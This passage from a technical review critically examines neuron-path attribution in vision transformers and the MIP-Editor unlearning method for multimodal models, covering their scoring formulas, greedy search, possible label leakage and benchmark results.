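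Recall also depends on parts of the model that a mask on feed-forward neurons does not cover. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) treats the attention links between the beginning of a passage and its continuation as essential to word-for-word recall, so a feed-forward neuron might matter only because it supplies something those links need. Eichin and colleagues blocked memorised text in Pythia by changing a small set of individual weights, mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers. Hou and colleagues' intervention had most of its effect in the later blocks of GPT-Neo. Both results could be correct, since the models and methods differ, but at least one intervention may have interrupted recall somewhere other than where the text is stored.

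There is stronger evidence that masks trained to keep recall find storage, because hard concrete recovered most of the neurons into which researchers had trained a sentence in the INJ benchmark. This evidence doesn't cover forgetting masks, which are trained for a different objective. The same benchmark could test them, though a forgetting mask might correctly select only a few of the injected neurons if removing those was enough to break the sentence. Another useful test would be whether the one percent of neurons that NeuMuter selects can preserve at least part of a passage on their own, as they should if they hold it.

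## Neuron paths: scoring one neuron per layer together

Researchers can also score several neurons together with a fixed formula, without training a mask. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored sets of one neuron from every layer, which they call neuron paths.

Their models were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. The models classified photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. Three of them had 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer, and the largest had 24 layers with 4,096 in each.

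### Why one neuron per layer

Wang and colleagues began by applying Dai and colleagues' single-neuron score to two models, ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16. The models have the same number of layers and neurons, the same patch size and the same images in their final training. They differ in their earlier training, in which ViT-B-16 learned to classify labelled images and MAE-B-16 learned to fill in hidden parts of images. For each image, the researchers recorded the layers of the five highest-scoring neurons. The distribution across layers in one model was almost the reverse of the distribution in the other.

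The researchers took this as a sign that single-neuron scores miss something. They argue that every layer should contain at least one important neuron, because vision models build up from simple patterns in the early layers to whole objects in the later ones. They compare this to human vision, where the cells near the retina and in the visual cortex may be the most sensitive, but the pathway between them matters just as much.

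This argument is not very convincing. The two models had different training, so their most influential neurons may really be in different layers. Requiring one neuron per layer hides this difference without explaining it, because every path then has the same distribution over the layers.

Information also doesn't have to pass through an important neuron in every layer. Each part of a transformer block has a skip connection, which carries the token's vector past that part unchanged. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* that the most influential routes through BERT used skip connections about three times as often as attention heads. They did not look at individual feed-forward neurons, but the vector can bypass those in the same way.

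Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use a less rigid design that can include several units from one layer. They start from a strongly active unit in an image model and zero it to see which units in the next layer depend on it. They keep the dependent units that also respond to similar images, then repeat the process from each of those. The circuit ends where there are no more strong connections. They test one unit at a time because the number of possible combinations doubles with every unit added.

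### The joint attribution score

Let w̄_n be the normal activation of the path's neuron in layer n, and let F be the probability that the model gives to the image's correct class. For a path through N layers, Wang and colleagues define the joint attribution score as

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

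The activations of all the neurons on the path rise together from zero to their normal values, while the rest of the network responds as usual. The researchers approximate the integral with 20 steps. For a path of one neuron, the formula is the same as Dai and colleagues'.

For a longer path, the natural extension of integrated gradients would be to multiply each neuron's activation by its own summed gradient and add up the results:

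$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_n}\,d\alpha = F(\bar w_1,\dots,\bar w_N)-F(0,\dots,0)$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which zeroing the whole path would lower the probability of the correct class. It follows from completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues established for integrated gradients. This version would detect neurons that can substitute for each other. In the toy network max(a, b), the pair scores 1, although each neuron alone scores 0.

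The published formula is different because its two sums run separately. It can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\Big)\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

Multiplying this out pairs each neuron's activation with every neuron's gradient, not only its own. Because of these extra products, called cross terms, the score may not equal the effect of zeroing the path.

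Suppose the output is a × b, where neuron a has an activation of 2 and neuron b has an activation of 1. As both neurons rise together from zero to these values, the gradient with respect to a averages 1/2 and the gradient with respect to b averages 1. Ordinary integrated gradients give 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is how much the output falls when both neurons are set to zero. The published formula gives (2 + 1) × (1/2 + 1) = 4.5. The additional 2.5 comes from the cross terms, 2 × 1 and 1 × 1/2, which multiply each neuron's activation by the other neuron's average gradient.

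The score also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a's activation is 4 instead of 2, but the network halves it before using it, so the output is still 2. The gradients now average 1/4 and 1. Ordinary integrated gradients still give 2, because the larger activation and the smaller gradient cancel out, but the published score rises to 5 × 1.25 = 6.25.

The published results suggest that this is more than a misprint. For the largest model, ViT-L-32, the selected paths had an average score of 1.0086, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 5.28 percentage points. If the score measured lost probability, zeroing a path would have to cut the correct class's probability from 1 to 0 on practically every image. Cross terms could easily produce such a high score. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses a score with the same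 cross terms for text.

### The greedy search

A model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons has about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths, too many to score. Wang and colleagues use a greedy search instead. They score every neuron in the first layer and keep the best one. Then they score it together with each neuron in the second layer, keep the best pair, and continue to the last layer without revising earlier choices.

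This reduces the number of candidates to 36,864, the same as the number of neurons. Each needs 20 gradient calculations, so one image still requires 737,280. Wang and colleagues estimate that an experiment on ImageNet's validation images takes 10 to 20 hours. Processing all 50,000 images in that time would require at least half a million calculations per second, so unless they used far fewer images, their code probably uses a faster method. They mention computing the scores in parallel, which could be done by raising all the neurons in a layer together, as Chang and colleagues did. That would need only 240 calculations per image, but it would produce a different score from the one they define.

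A greedy search can miss the best path, most likely when neurons can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is a + 3 × max(b, c), where a and b are in the first layer, c is in the second, and all three activations are 1. The search first considers a and b alone. Neuron a scores 1, while b scores 0 because c can replace it, so the search keeps a. Zeroing a and c lowers the output from 4 to 3. Zeroing b and c would have lowered it to 1, but the search has already rejected b. If b and c were in the same layer, no path could contain both.

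The score considers neurons jointly, but the first neuron is still chosen on its own, and every later choice depends on it. Lu and colleagues, who used a similar search on BERT, acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the best result. They compared each of 100 selected routes with 1,000 random alternatives, and the selected routes beat nearly all of them. This shows that the search does much better than chance, but not that it comes close to the optimum, because a random sample of 1,000 would almost never include the best route.

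The cross terms can also mislead the search. Suppose the neurons already on the path have activations that add up to A and summed gradients that add up to G. If adding a candidate with activation w̄ and summed gradient g leaves the other gradients unchanged, the new score is

$$(A+\bar w)(G+g)=AG+Ag+\bar wG+\bar wg$$

Only the last term, w̄g, is the candidate's own contribution to the output. With A = 10 and G = 2, a candidate with w̄ = 1 and g = 0.5 brings the score to 27.5. A candidate with w̄ = 5 and g = 0 brings the score to 30, so the search picks the second candidate even though it has no effect on the output. The problem tends to grow in later layers, where A and G include more neurons.

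### Zeroing the path

A deletion test can show whether the search finds influential neurons, whatever the score's faults. For each image, Wang and colleagues found a path and set its neurons to zero, then measured accuracy over all the images. In a second experiment, they doubled the activations instead. They compared their method with two others that also select one neuron per layer. One takes the neuron with the largest activation, and the other, Influence Pattern, is their adaptation of Lu and colleagues' method. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

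| Model | Intervention | Largest activation | Influence Pattern | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Zeroing | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | Zeroing | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | Zeroing | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | Zeroing | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |
| ViT-B-16 | Doubling | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | Doubling | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | Doubling | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
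| MAE-B-16 | Doubling | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

Selecting neurons by joint score identified the most influential neurons in every model. Wang and colleagues also report that their paths had the highest joint attribution scores, but this is not evidence for the method, because the search selects neurons to maximise that score. The score is also a poor predictor of which models zeroing will damage most. The paths in MAE-B-16 had by far the lowest average score, 0.0095, but zeroing them did the most damage.

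Zeroing only 12 of the 36,864 neurons lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points, a surprisingly large loss for so few neurons. The other three models kept nearly all their accuracy, so for most images they either did not need the path or could compensate for its loss. Their knowledge may be spread out or duplicated, or the search may have missed the best path.

The comparison with Influence Pattern is a fairly direct test of the joint score. Both methods select the same number of neurons from the same layers with a greedy search, and both average gradients over a gradual rise from zero. The intended difference is how they score the neurons. Lu and colleagues' original measure follows the influence of an input through a chain of nodes π₀, π₁ and so on to the output, multiplying the gradients between neighbours:

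$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\left[\prod_{i}\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial \pi_{i-1}}\right]$$

The average is taken over inputs between a baseline and the real input. If the gradients along a chain are 2, 0.5 and 3, the influence is their product, 3. Like the joint score, this measure considers nodes together, but it is used to find a chain in which each node affects the next, whereas the joint score is used to find a set of neurons that affects the output.

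However, Wang and colleagues' formula for Influence Pattern ends at a neuron in the final layer and leaves out the gradient from that neuron to the correct class. If their code matches the formula, the method selects neurons that transmit information about the image, whether or not that information helps the model classify it. The largest-activation method does not use the correct class either, so part of the joint score's advantage may come from being the only method that does.

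Doubling the neurons selected by the joint score raised the models' accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but the researchers had used the true class to choose which neurons to strengthen. They could not have used this method to improve accuracy on unlabeled images.

The most useful baseline would have been to zero the neuron in each layer with the highest score under Dai and colleagues' method, which also uses the correct class. This would have shown how much the joint score adds, and Wang and colleagues had already computed Dai's score for two of the models. They also did not zero randomly chosen neurons, although the small effect of zeroing the most active ones suggests that zeroing random ones would do little damage to the three ViT models.

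Lu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on BERT, using whole token vectors at a given layer as units instead of neurons. In a retention test on seven language tasks, they kept only the selected vectors and replaced the others with zeros. The model's accuracy was 96% to 100% when their joint search chose the vectors across layers. They also chose vectors separately in each layer by conductance, a gradient-based score that measures how much of the input's influence passes through a unit. Accuracy was then 3 to 12 points lower than with the joint search on six tasks and 27 points lower on the seventh.

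Scoring units jointly helped, but on most tasks conductance, which scores each unit separately, came close. Another single-unit score, which averages the gradient without considering how the unit responds to the input, left accuracies of only 49% to 71%. On six of the seven tasks, the two single-unit scores differed more from each other than conductance did from the joint search. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than whether it scores units separately or together.

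Neither experiment shows that the selected neurons are specific to one piece of knowledge. Wang and colleagues zeroed each image's path and tested the model on that image, but not on a retain set of other images. The 12 neurons in MAE-B-16 might be necessary for recognising almost anything, like the few neurons whose removal made language models produce nonsense.

The researchers offer indirect evidence of specificity. They counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths for images of the same class, and at most layers a few neurons appeared much more often than the rest. Classes with similar meanings also tended to use similar neurons. The overlap could reflect shared knowledge, or it could arise because the pictures look alike, as with the untrained networks in *Modularity in Transformers*. To test specificity, researchers would need to zero the path for one class and measure accuracy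 on the others.

### Keeping only the path

Wang and colleagues also ran a retention test. They changed the search to select the top 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 neurons in each layer, then zeroed 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the other feed-forward neurons. The search still scores one candidate at a time, together with the neurons from earlier layers, so it does not compare different groups within a layer.

Keeping five neurons per layer worked best, and accuracy declined when Wang and colleagues kept more. In one comparison, a 12-layer model reached 54.1% accuracy with 60 of its 36,864 neurons kept and the rest set to zero. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. They conclude that only a few neurons are important and that most are redundant or even harmful.

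The way the researchers chose the neurons undermines this result, which would otherwise be some of the strongest evidence for localised storage in any deletion or retention experiment. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class. For each class, the researchers found the top neurons for 40 of the images, kept the neurons that appeared most often, and used them to test the other 10 images. The test images were new, but the researchers had to know each image's true class to decide which neurons to keep, so the choice of neurons could reveal the class.

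Suppose a model for distinguishing cats from dogs has only two neurons, and neither responds to the image. One always adds 1 to the score for "cat", and the other always adds 1 to the score for "dog". The intact model can only guess. If a researcher keeps only the first neuron for images of cats and only the second for images of dogs, accuracy rises to 100%, although neither neuron contains any information about the image.

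Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that a similar leak can occur when researchers select parts of an input, such as words in a medical note. If the selection depends on the true label, the selected parts can predict the label better than the whole input does. In one example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital based on the full discharge note, but hiding the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%. They also found leaks when they applied widely used attribution methods to real clinical data.

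The leak can occur even when the selected parts contain no misleading information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) considers classifiers retrained on images with some pixels removed. Such a classifier can learn to recognise the class from the positions of the missing pixels. Wang and colleagues did not retrain their models, so any leak in their test would have to work through surviving neurons that favour one class, as in the example of cats and dogs.

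Lu and colleagues' retention test may contain a leak of this kind. They selected vectors by their effect on the gap between the correct and incorrect words' scores, and kept those belonging to words that favoured the correct one. On a test of whether pronouns such as "himself" agree in gender, the intact model was right 73% of the time, and the model with only the selected vectors was right 99% of the time. Removing most of a network is unlikely to improve its grammar that much. The selection more likely removed the evidence for the wrong answer.

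Wang and colleagues could check for a leak by using the neurons of the wrong class. If the model classifies a photograph of a rocket as a mushroom when it keeps only its mushroom neurons, the answer is coming from the selection. They could also choose the neurons for the class the intact model predicts, which requires no label. Jethani and colleagues proved that a selection based only on the input cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the full input, although such a selection can still make the predicted class look more likely than it should.

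One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons is consistent with the suspected leak. When they kept the five most active neurons per layer instead of the five with the highest joint scores, accuracy was 53.2%, only 0.9 points lower. In the deletion test, though, removing the most active neuron in each layer had almost no effect on the ViT models. Neurons can be sufficient for classification without being necessary, but if the researchers also chose the most active neurons separately for each class, both selections could have revealed the correct class.

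A leak might also explain why keeping five neurons per layer worked better than keeping fifty. A retention curve should not normally fall as more neurons are kept, wherever the knowledge is stored. But a longer list for each class would probably include more neurons that serve many classes, so the selection would favour the correct answer less strongly. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the additional neurons are harmful, is also possible. Only a test without the true labels could distinguish between the two explanations.

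## Paths against single neurons: the top-k retention curves

Wang and colleagues compared their paths with other sets of one neuron per layer, but not with a ranking from a single-neuron method. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, released by Kunhao Li, Wenhao Li and colleagues in November 2025, makes such a comparison over a wide range of k. It introduces MIP-Editor, an unlearning method for models that accept images as well as text. Li and colleagues argue that methods such as DEPN and MANU, which score neurons in isolation, don't capture how information passes from layer to layer and so remove knowledge unevenly across images and text. They also argue that zeroing the neurons most important to the forget set can break paths the model needs for other knowledge.

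They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model from Alibaba with about three billion parameters. Its vision part turns an image into token vectors, and its language part processes those vectors together with the question. The vision part has 32 layers of 3,420 feed-forward neurons each, and the language part has 36 layers of 11,008 each, for a total of 505,728.

The MIP-Editor researchers tested mainly on MLLMU-Bench, the collection of invented people on which Liu and colleagues had tested MANU. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) introduced the collection, which has seven image questions and seven text-only questions for each person. The researchers usually tried to remove the model's knowledge of 25 people, or 5% of the collection.

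### One score for text and another for images

For text-only questions, MIP-Editor scores a path through the language layers. Let w̃_n be the normal activation of the path's neuron in layer n, and let F be the probability of the correct answer. The score is

$$\mathrm{IGI}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde w_n\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde w_1,\dots,\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde w_N\right)}{\partial w_l}$$

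This is Wang and colleagues' joint attribution score, apart from a constant factor of m, which doesn't affect the ranking. It therefore has the same cross terms, which multiply one neuron's activation by another neuron's gradient.

For questions with an image, the method scores a path through the vision layers. It uses G, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, and squares each gradient:

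$$\mathrm{IFI}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde z_n\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial G\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde z_1,\dots,\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde z_N\right)}{\partial z_l}\right)^2$$

The squared gradients approximate part of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes. Li, Li and colleagues consider this a better signal for vision layers, where many parameters are redundant. They report no experiment that swaps the two scores, so it is hard to tell whether squaring helps.

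Squaring removes the sign of the gradient. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and G rises at a constant rate of 0.5 with the first and falls at the same rate with the second. Integrated gradients give them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. With squared gradients, both get 0.25 per step, although zeroing the second neuron would make the correct answer more likely. An image path can therefore include neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer.

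The search for a path is greedy, as in Wang and colleagues' method. With one neuron per layer, the two paths together contain 68 neurons, or 0.013% of the total. The researchers released their code, *MIP-Editor*, with ready-made paths for Qwen2.5-VL and warned that computing new ones may take several hours.

### Zeroing the path and retraining it

The researchers then set the activations of the path's neurons to zero. They expect this to block the unwanted knowledge but also to damage other knowledge that depends on the same neurons, so they retrain those neurons while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

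The retraining uses a technique called representation misdirection. Let h(x) be the vector that the original model computes for an input x at one chosen layer, and let ĥ(x) be the edited model's vector at the same place. For each example x_f in the forget set, the researchers set a target that points in a random direction u:

$$v=\lambda\,\lVert h(x_f)\rVert\,u$$

They then train the path's neurons to minimise

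$$\lVert\hat h(x_f)-v\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert\hat h(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert^2$$

averaged over the forget examples x_f and the retain examples x_r. The first term moves the vectors for the forget set towards a meaningless target. If h(x_f) has length 10 and λ is 2, for example, the target is a vector of length 20 in a random direction, and in a space of 2,048 dimensions such a direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the original one. The second term keeps the vectors for the retain set where they were.

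The neurons in MIP-Editor thus don't stay at zero, unlike those in selective pruning or MANU. The retraining could not work if MIP-Editor set all of a neuron's weights to zero. The gradient for a neuron's value vector is proportional to its activation, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its value vector. If the activation and value vector are both zero, both gradients are zero and training can't change the neuron's weights. Some of the weights must therefore survive the zeroing, but the published description does not specify which.

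A loss measured at one layer also can't train the neurons in later layers, because they have no effect on it. The researchers describe another loss, the ordinary training loss on the correct answers for the retain set, which would train neurons in every layer. They leave it out of their final formula, though their results suggest they used it.

### The retention curves

To compare path scoring with single-neuron scoring, the researchers ranked the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-3B once with their path scores and once with MANU's score. For each ranking, they kept the top k neurons in every layer of both parts of the model and zeroed the rest. They then measured, without retraining, how well the model wrote answers to questions from the forget and retain sets.

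The model did badly under both rankings when few neurons were kept. With the path ranking, performance began to improve markedly once k passed 32 and peaked at about 512. With MANU's ranking, performance came close to the path ranking's level only when k was near 8,192.

These numbers are easier to judge as shares of the model's neurons:

| Neurons kept per layer | Share of language neurons | Share of vision neurons | Share of all neurons |
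|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 512 | 4.7% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| 8,192 | 74.4% | 100% | 80.0% |

The path ranking thus reached its best performance with about 7% of the neurons, while MANU's needed about 80% to come close. At k = 8,192 the vision part is intact, since its layers have only 3,420 neurons each. The last stretch of MANU's curve therefore depends only on which language neurons are missing.

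Seven percent is also a lot of neurons, about 35,000. Wang and colleagues' image classifiers did best with only five neurons per layer, but they had to choose one of 1,000 classes, whereas Qwen has to write a sentence. Wang and colleagues also chose neurons separately for each class, so the choice of neurons could have revealed the answer. The same could have happened here if the researchers chose neurons separately for each question, because the path score uses the correct answer and MANU's doesn't. A single selection for all questions could reveal much less about each answer.

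A peak at k = 512 is surprising because when k reaches the full width of the layers, nothing is zeroed and the model is back to normal. Either the model wrote better answers with 93% of its neurons switched off than with all of them on, or the curve dipped after the peak and recovered later.

The measure of performance might explain part of this. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order. If the reference is "She works as a nurse in Lisbon" and the model writes "She works as a teacher in Lisbon", six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86, although the occupation is wrong. A model can therefore raise its score a good deal by recovering grammar and the usual form of an answer. The researchers treat performance on both sets as a sign of how much general knowledge survives.

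### Why MANU's ranking would do badly in this test

MANU's score was not meant for choosing which neurons to keep. It divides by a neuron's importance on the retain set, so the neurons that matter little for other data rank highest.

This order makes sense for deletion, but a retention test keeps those specialised neurons and discards the rest. The neurons the model needs for grammar, for reading the question or for producing any answer at all would tend to rank near the bottom, so performance would recover only once k was very large. The researchers observed this pattern, which would occur even if scoring neurons in groups had no advantage.

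The path scores have no such penalty. Balogh's work on GPT-2 and later work on Llama-2-7B showed that gradient-based scores tend to be high for neurons that promote common function words or punctuation, whatever the question. Keeping these neurons helps a lot in a retention test, but they are the wrong ones to remove for unlearning. A ranking could therefore do well on these curves *because* it is unselective.

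The two rankings also use different information. MANU's score depends only on how active a neuron is, while the path scores depend on gradients of the probability of the correct answer. In Lu and colleagues' retention test on BERT, the choice between two single-unit scores usually mattered more than the choice between single and joint scoring.

The path ranking is also less of a group ranking than it appears. The cross terms make a candidate's score depend on the totals for the neurons already on the path, but those totals are the same for every candidate in the layer. If adding a candidate leaves the other gradients unchanged, its rank depends only on its own activation and gradient, and the earlier layers affect only how these two are weighted. For k = 512, the search would then come close to scoring neurons individually and taking the top 512, without checking whether they duplicate one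 another. In practice, gradients change somewhat when a neuron joins the path, which restores some of the joint effect.

The comparison also does not test the idea that every layer should contribute. The researchers took the top k neurons in each layer under both rankings, so MANU's selection covered the layers as evenly as theirs.

The most useful control would have been a third curve for Dai and colleagues' single-neuron score. That score uses gradients and the correct answer but ignores the other neurons, so a gap between its curve and the path curve would be fairly good evidence for scoring neurons together. A curve for MANU's importance on the forget set alone, without the division, would show how much the ratio contributes to the late rise. The researchers could also have kept the neurons with the lowest MANU scores, which should work better than keeping the highest if the explanation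 above is right. Without a curve for random neurons, we can't tell whether MANU's ranking did better or worse than chance.

The curves don't help much in determining whether storage is localised or distributed either. A model that can't form a sentence can't name anybody's profession, so the neurons needed for ordinary language would determine the curve's shape even if each person's profile occupied only ten neurons. A better measure would be the difference between performance on the forget and retain sets at each k, ideally alongside curves from networks where researchers already know how concentrated the knowledge is.

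### Zeroing the top five neurons

The researchers also ran a small deletion test on the same model. They zeroed the five neurons ranked highest by each of MIP-Editor, MANU and a simple activity score, and measured the change in the model's prediction for the correct answer. Zeroing MIP-Editor's neurons caused the largest change, and the researchers conclude that these neurons are more critical.

This comparison is fairer to MANU, whose score is meant for deletion, but it averages absolute changes. If zeroing one set of neurons lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.3, and zeroing another raises it from 0.6 to 0.9, both count as a change of 0.3, though only the drop could mean that the model had lost the fact. An increase is a real possibility because the image score ignores the sign of the gradient. Balogh also found that zeroing the top-ranked neurons in GPT-2's last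 layer usually made the correct answer more likely.

The size of the change also does not show which knowledge was lost, because the researchers do not report the shifts on the forget and retain sets separately. The test therefore supports only the narrow claim that gradient-based path scores find more influential neurons than activity-based scores do. Chang and colleagues' experiments with memorised text give some reason to expect this, since zeroing neurons ranked by integrated gradients did more damage to the target text than zeroing those ranked by activity.

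### Results of the full method

For the main experiment, the researchers ran the whole procedure, including the retraining, and compared it with several other methods. They also used CLEAR, a set of questions about 200 invented authors with portraits. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly after each method tried to remove 5% of the people. A good method lowers the first number in each pair and leaves the second unchanged.

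| Method | MLLMU-Bench, with image: forget / retain | MLLMU-Bench, text only: forget / retain | CLEAR, with image: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 / 37.7 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 72.3 / 73.4 |
| Gradient difference | 32.0 / 32.8 | 46.4 / 43.2 | 27.7 / 23.0 |
| MANU | 36.0 / 34.5 | 30.8 / 34.7 | 78.7 / 78.0 |
| MIP-Editor | 4.8 / 58.2 | 9.6 / 36.8 | 3.2 / 24.1 |

Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while continuing to train it on the retain set.

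The first column contains MIP-Editor's best result. Accuracy fell by 88% of its original value on the forget set and rose by 54% on the retain set. The researchers describe the rise as better retention of general knowledge, but a method that only preserved knowledge would have left retain accuracy near 37.7%. The rise probably occurred because the model received further training on the retain set, which the researchers also used to measure retention. The loss in their final formula would not produce such a gain, because it only holds the retain vectors in place.

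An accuracy of 4.8% is also too low for forgetting alone to explain. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had never been trained on the profiles in the forget set, and it answered 36.7% of the image questions about them correctly. If Qwen had only lost its knowledge of the 25 people, its accuracy should have stayed near the level of guessing. It must instead have avoided the correct option or given no valid answer.

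On CLEAR, MIP-Editor reduced accuracy on the retain set from 73.4% to 24.1%, a loss of about two thirds. Gradient difference did the same. The researchers warn that small changes in the learning rate or batch size often make models collapse completely on CLEAR, and they treat these results as supplementary. Their caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to their good results on CLEAR. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 6.4% on the forget set and rose from 43.5% to 52.7% on the retain set.

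On MLLMU-Bench, the effect on LLaVA was much smaller. For questions with an image, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 38.4% on the forget set and from 51.6% to 47.2% on the retain set. The forget set lost 14 points more than the retain set, so the effect was still somewhat selective.

Two of the researchers' examples from Qwen illustrate the forgetting. Asked about the main activity of a person who was attending school, the edited model replied that she enjoyed painting in her free time. Asked to describe a portrait of an author standing in a rocky landscape with a book, it described a different woman in a lush meadow with a map. The rocks and the book are visible in the picture, so a model with no knowledge of the author should still have been able to mention them. In this case the edit seems to have gone well beyond removing a fact about a person and disturbed how the model processes the image.

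### Other tests of MIP-Editor and MANU

MANU barely worked on LLaVA-1.5-7B when the MIP-Editor researchers tested it. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 56.8% to 56.0% on questions with images and from 50.4% to 48.8% on text questions, an average loss of 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues, who developed MANU, had reported an average loss of 10.5 points over both kinds of question, from 51.7% to 41.3%, on the same model and benchmark with the same share of people to forget. The MIP-Editor researchers may have zeroed too few neurons. They say that all the methods used the same training settings, but MANU involves no training, and they do not give its main setting, the percentage of neurons to zero.

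Later groups tested both methods independently. *CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA-1.5-7B and UMU-Bench, which tests the same facts with and without an image, with 5% of the people to be forgotten. Chen, He and colleagues used MLLMU-Bench with 10% to be forgotten. The table again shows accuracy on the forget and retain sets.

| Test | No unlearning | MIP-Editor | MANU |
|---|---|---|---|
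| UMU-Bench, with image | 68.0 / 69.5 | 32.0 / 33.8 | 60.0 / 63.4 |
| UMU-Bench, text only | 82.0 / 67.0 | 44.0 / 31.4 | 72.0 / 59.2 |
| MLLMU-Bench, with image | 38.8 / 36.7 | 40.8 / 25.3 | 41.2 / 33.3 |

On UMU-Bench, MIP-Editor removed a great deal of knowledge, but about as much from the retain set as from the forget set. With images, scores fell by 36.0 points on the forget set and 35.7 on the retain set. MANU did less damage but was hardly more selective, with losses of 8.0 and 6.1 points. Li, Tan and colleagues tested these methods against their own, so they had less reason to look for settings that suited MIP-Editor and MANU.

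Chen, He and colleagues searched for good settings, trying 27 combinations for MIP-Editor and three for MANU. For each method, they kept the combination with the best average of forgetting and general performance. Still, neither method lowered accuracy on the forget set, and MIP-Editor lost 11 points on the retain set. MIP-Editor tied for first place among ten methods in their overall ranking, with a score of 0.647, mainly because it preserved the model's general abilities. Its forgetting score was 0.717, compared with 0.687 for the model before any unlearning.

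They also tested the measures of forgetting by checking how well each one separates models that have learned the profiles from models that haven't. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604 and ROUGE-L scored 0.870. Multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench is therefore weak evidence for or against forgetting. By ROUGE-L, MIP-Editor did slightly better in their test. The score on the forget set fell from 0.242 to 0.217, compared with 0.207 for a model that never saw the profiles. But the score on the retain set also fell, from 0.231 to 0.214.

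### What the zeroing contributed

MIP-Editor repeats its experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with parts of the method removed or replaced. This is the paper's most informative part on the question of storage, because one version zeroes the path without retraining.

| Version | With image: forget / retain | Text only: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 39.2 / 37.7 | 49.6 / 47.2 |
| Full method | 4.8 / 58.2 | 9.3 / 36.3 |
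| Zeroing without retraining | 43.6 / 46.0 | 42.8 / 52.1 |
| Zeroing, then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.4 / 42.2 | 34.4 / 31.6 |
| Misdirection of the whole model, no zeroing | 8.0 / 14.7 | 12.0 / 11.0 |
| Full method on neurons chosen by activity | 2.4 / 2.1 | 2.4 / 2.2 |
| Text path only | 36.0 / 31.6 | 41.6 / 46.0 |
| Image path only | 32.0 / 33.5 | 49.6 / 47.6 |

Zeroing the path did not remove the knowledge. With the path zeroed, the model answered 43.6% of the forget questions with an image correctly, up from 39.2%. Accuracy on text-only questions fell by 6.8 points, much less than with the full method. Nearly all of the forgetting therefore came from the retraining.

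As with the vision transformers that were barely affected by removing a path, the knowledge may be spread out or duplicated, or the search may have chosen the wrong neurons. The result makes it unlikely that the path holds the only copy of what the model knows about these people.

Retraining could block the knowledge even if the path never stored it. Even with one neuron per layer, the path's neurons have about 340,000 incoming and outgoing weights. If the researchers trained all of them, the model could probably learn to recognise 25 people and scramble its own processing whenever one appears. The misdirection loss rewards something close to this. The possibility is worth taking seriously because Hase and Bansal found that a fact can be edited in a different place from where it seems to be stored.

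Another experiment by the researchers supports this reading. They trained a small classifier to tell from the edited model's outputs whether a question came from the forget set or the retain set. It was right more than 85% of the time for MIP-Editor, but only about half the time on MLLMU-Bench for the other methods. The researchers take this as a sign that MIP-Editor separates specific from general knowledge. But a model that had never learned about these people should not respond so differently to questions about them than to questions about other strangers. The difference could also create a new privacy leak, since the model's behaviour would reveal who had asked for their data to be removed.

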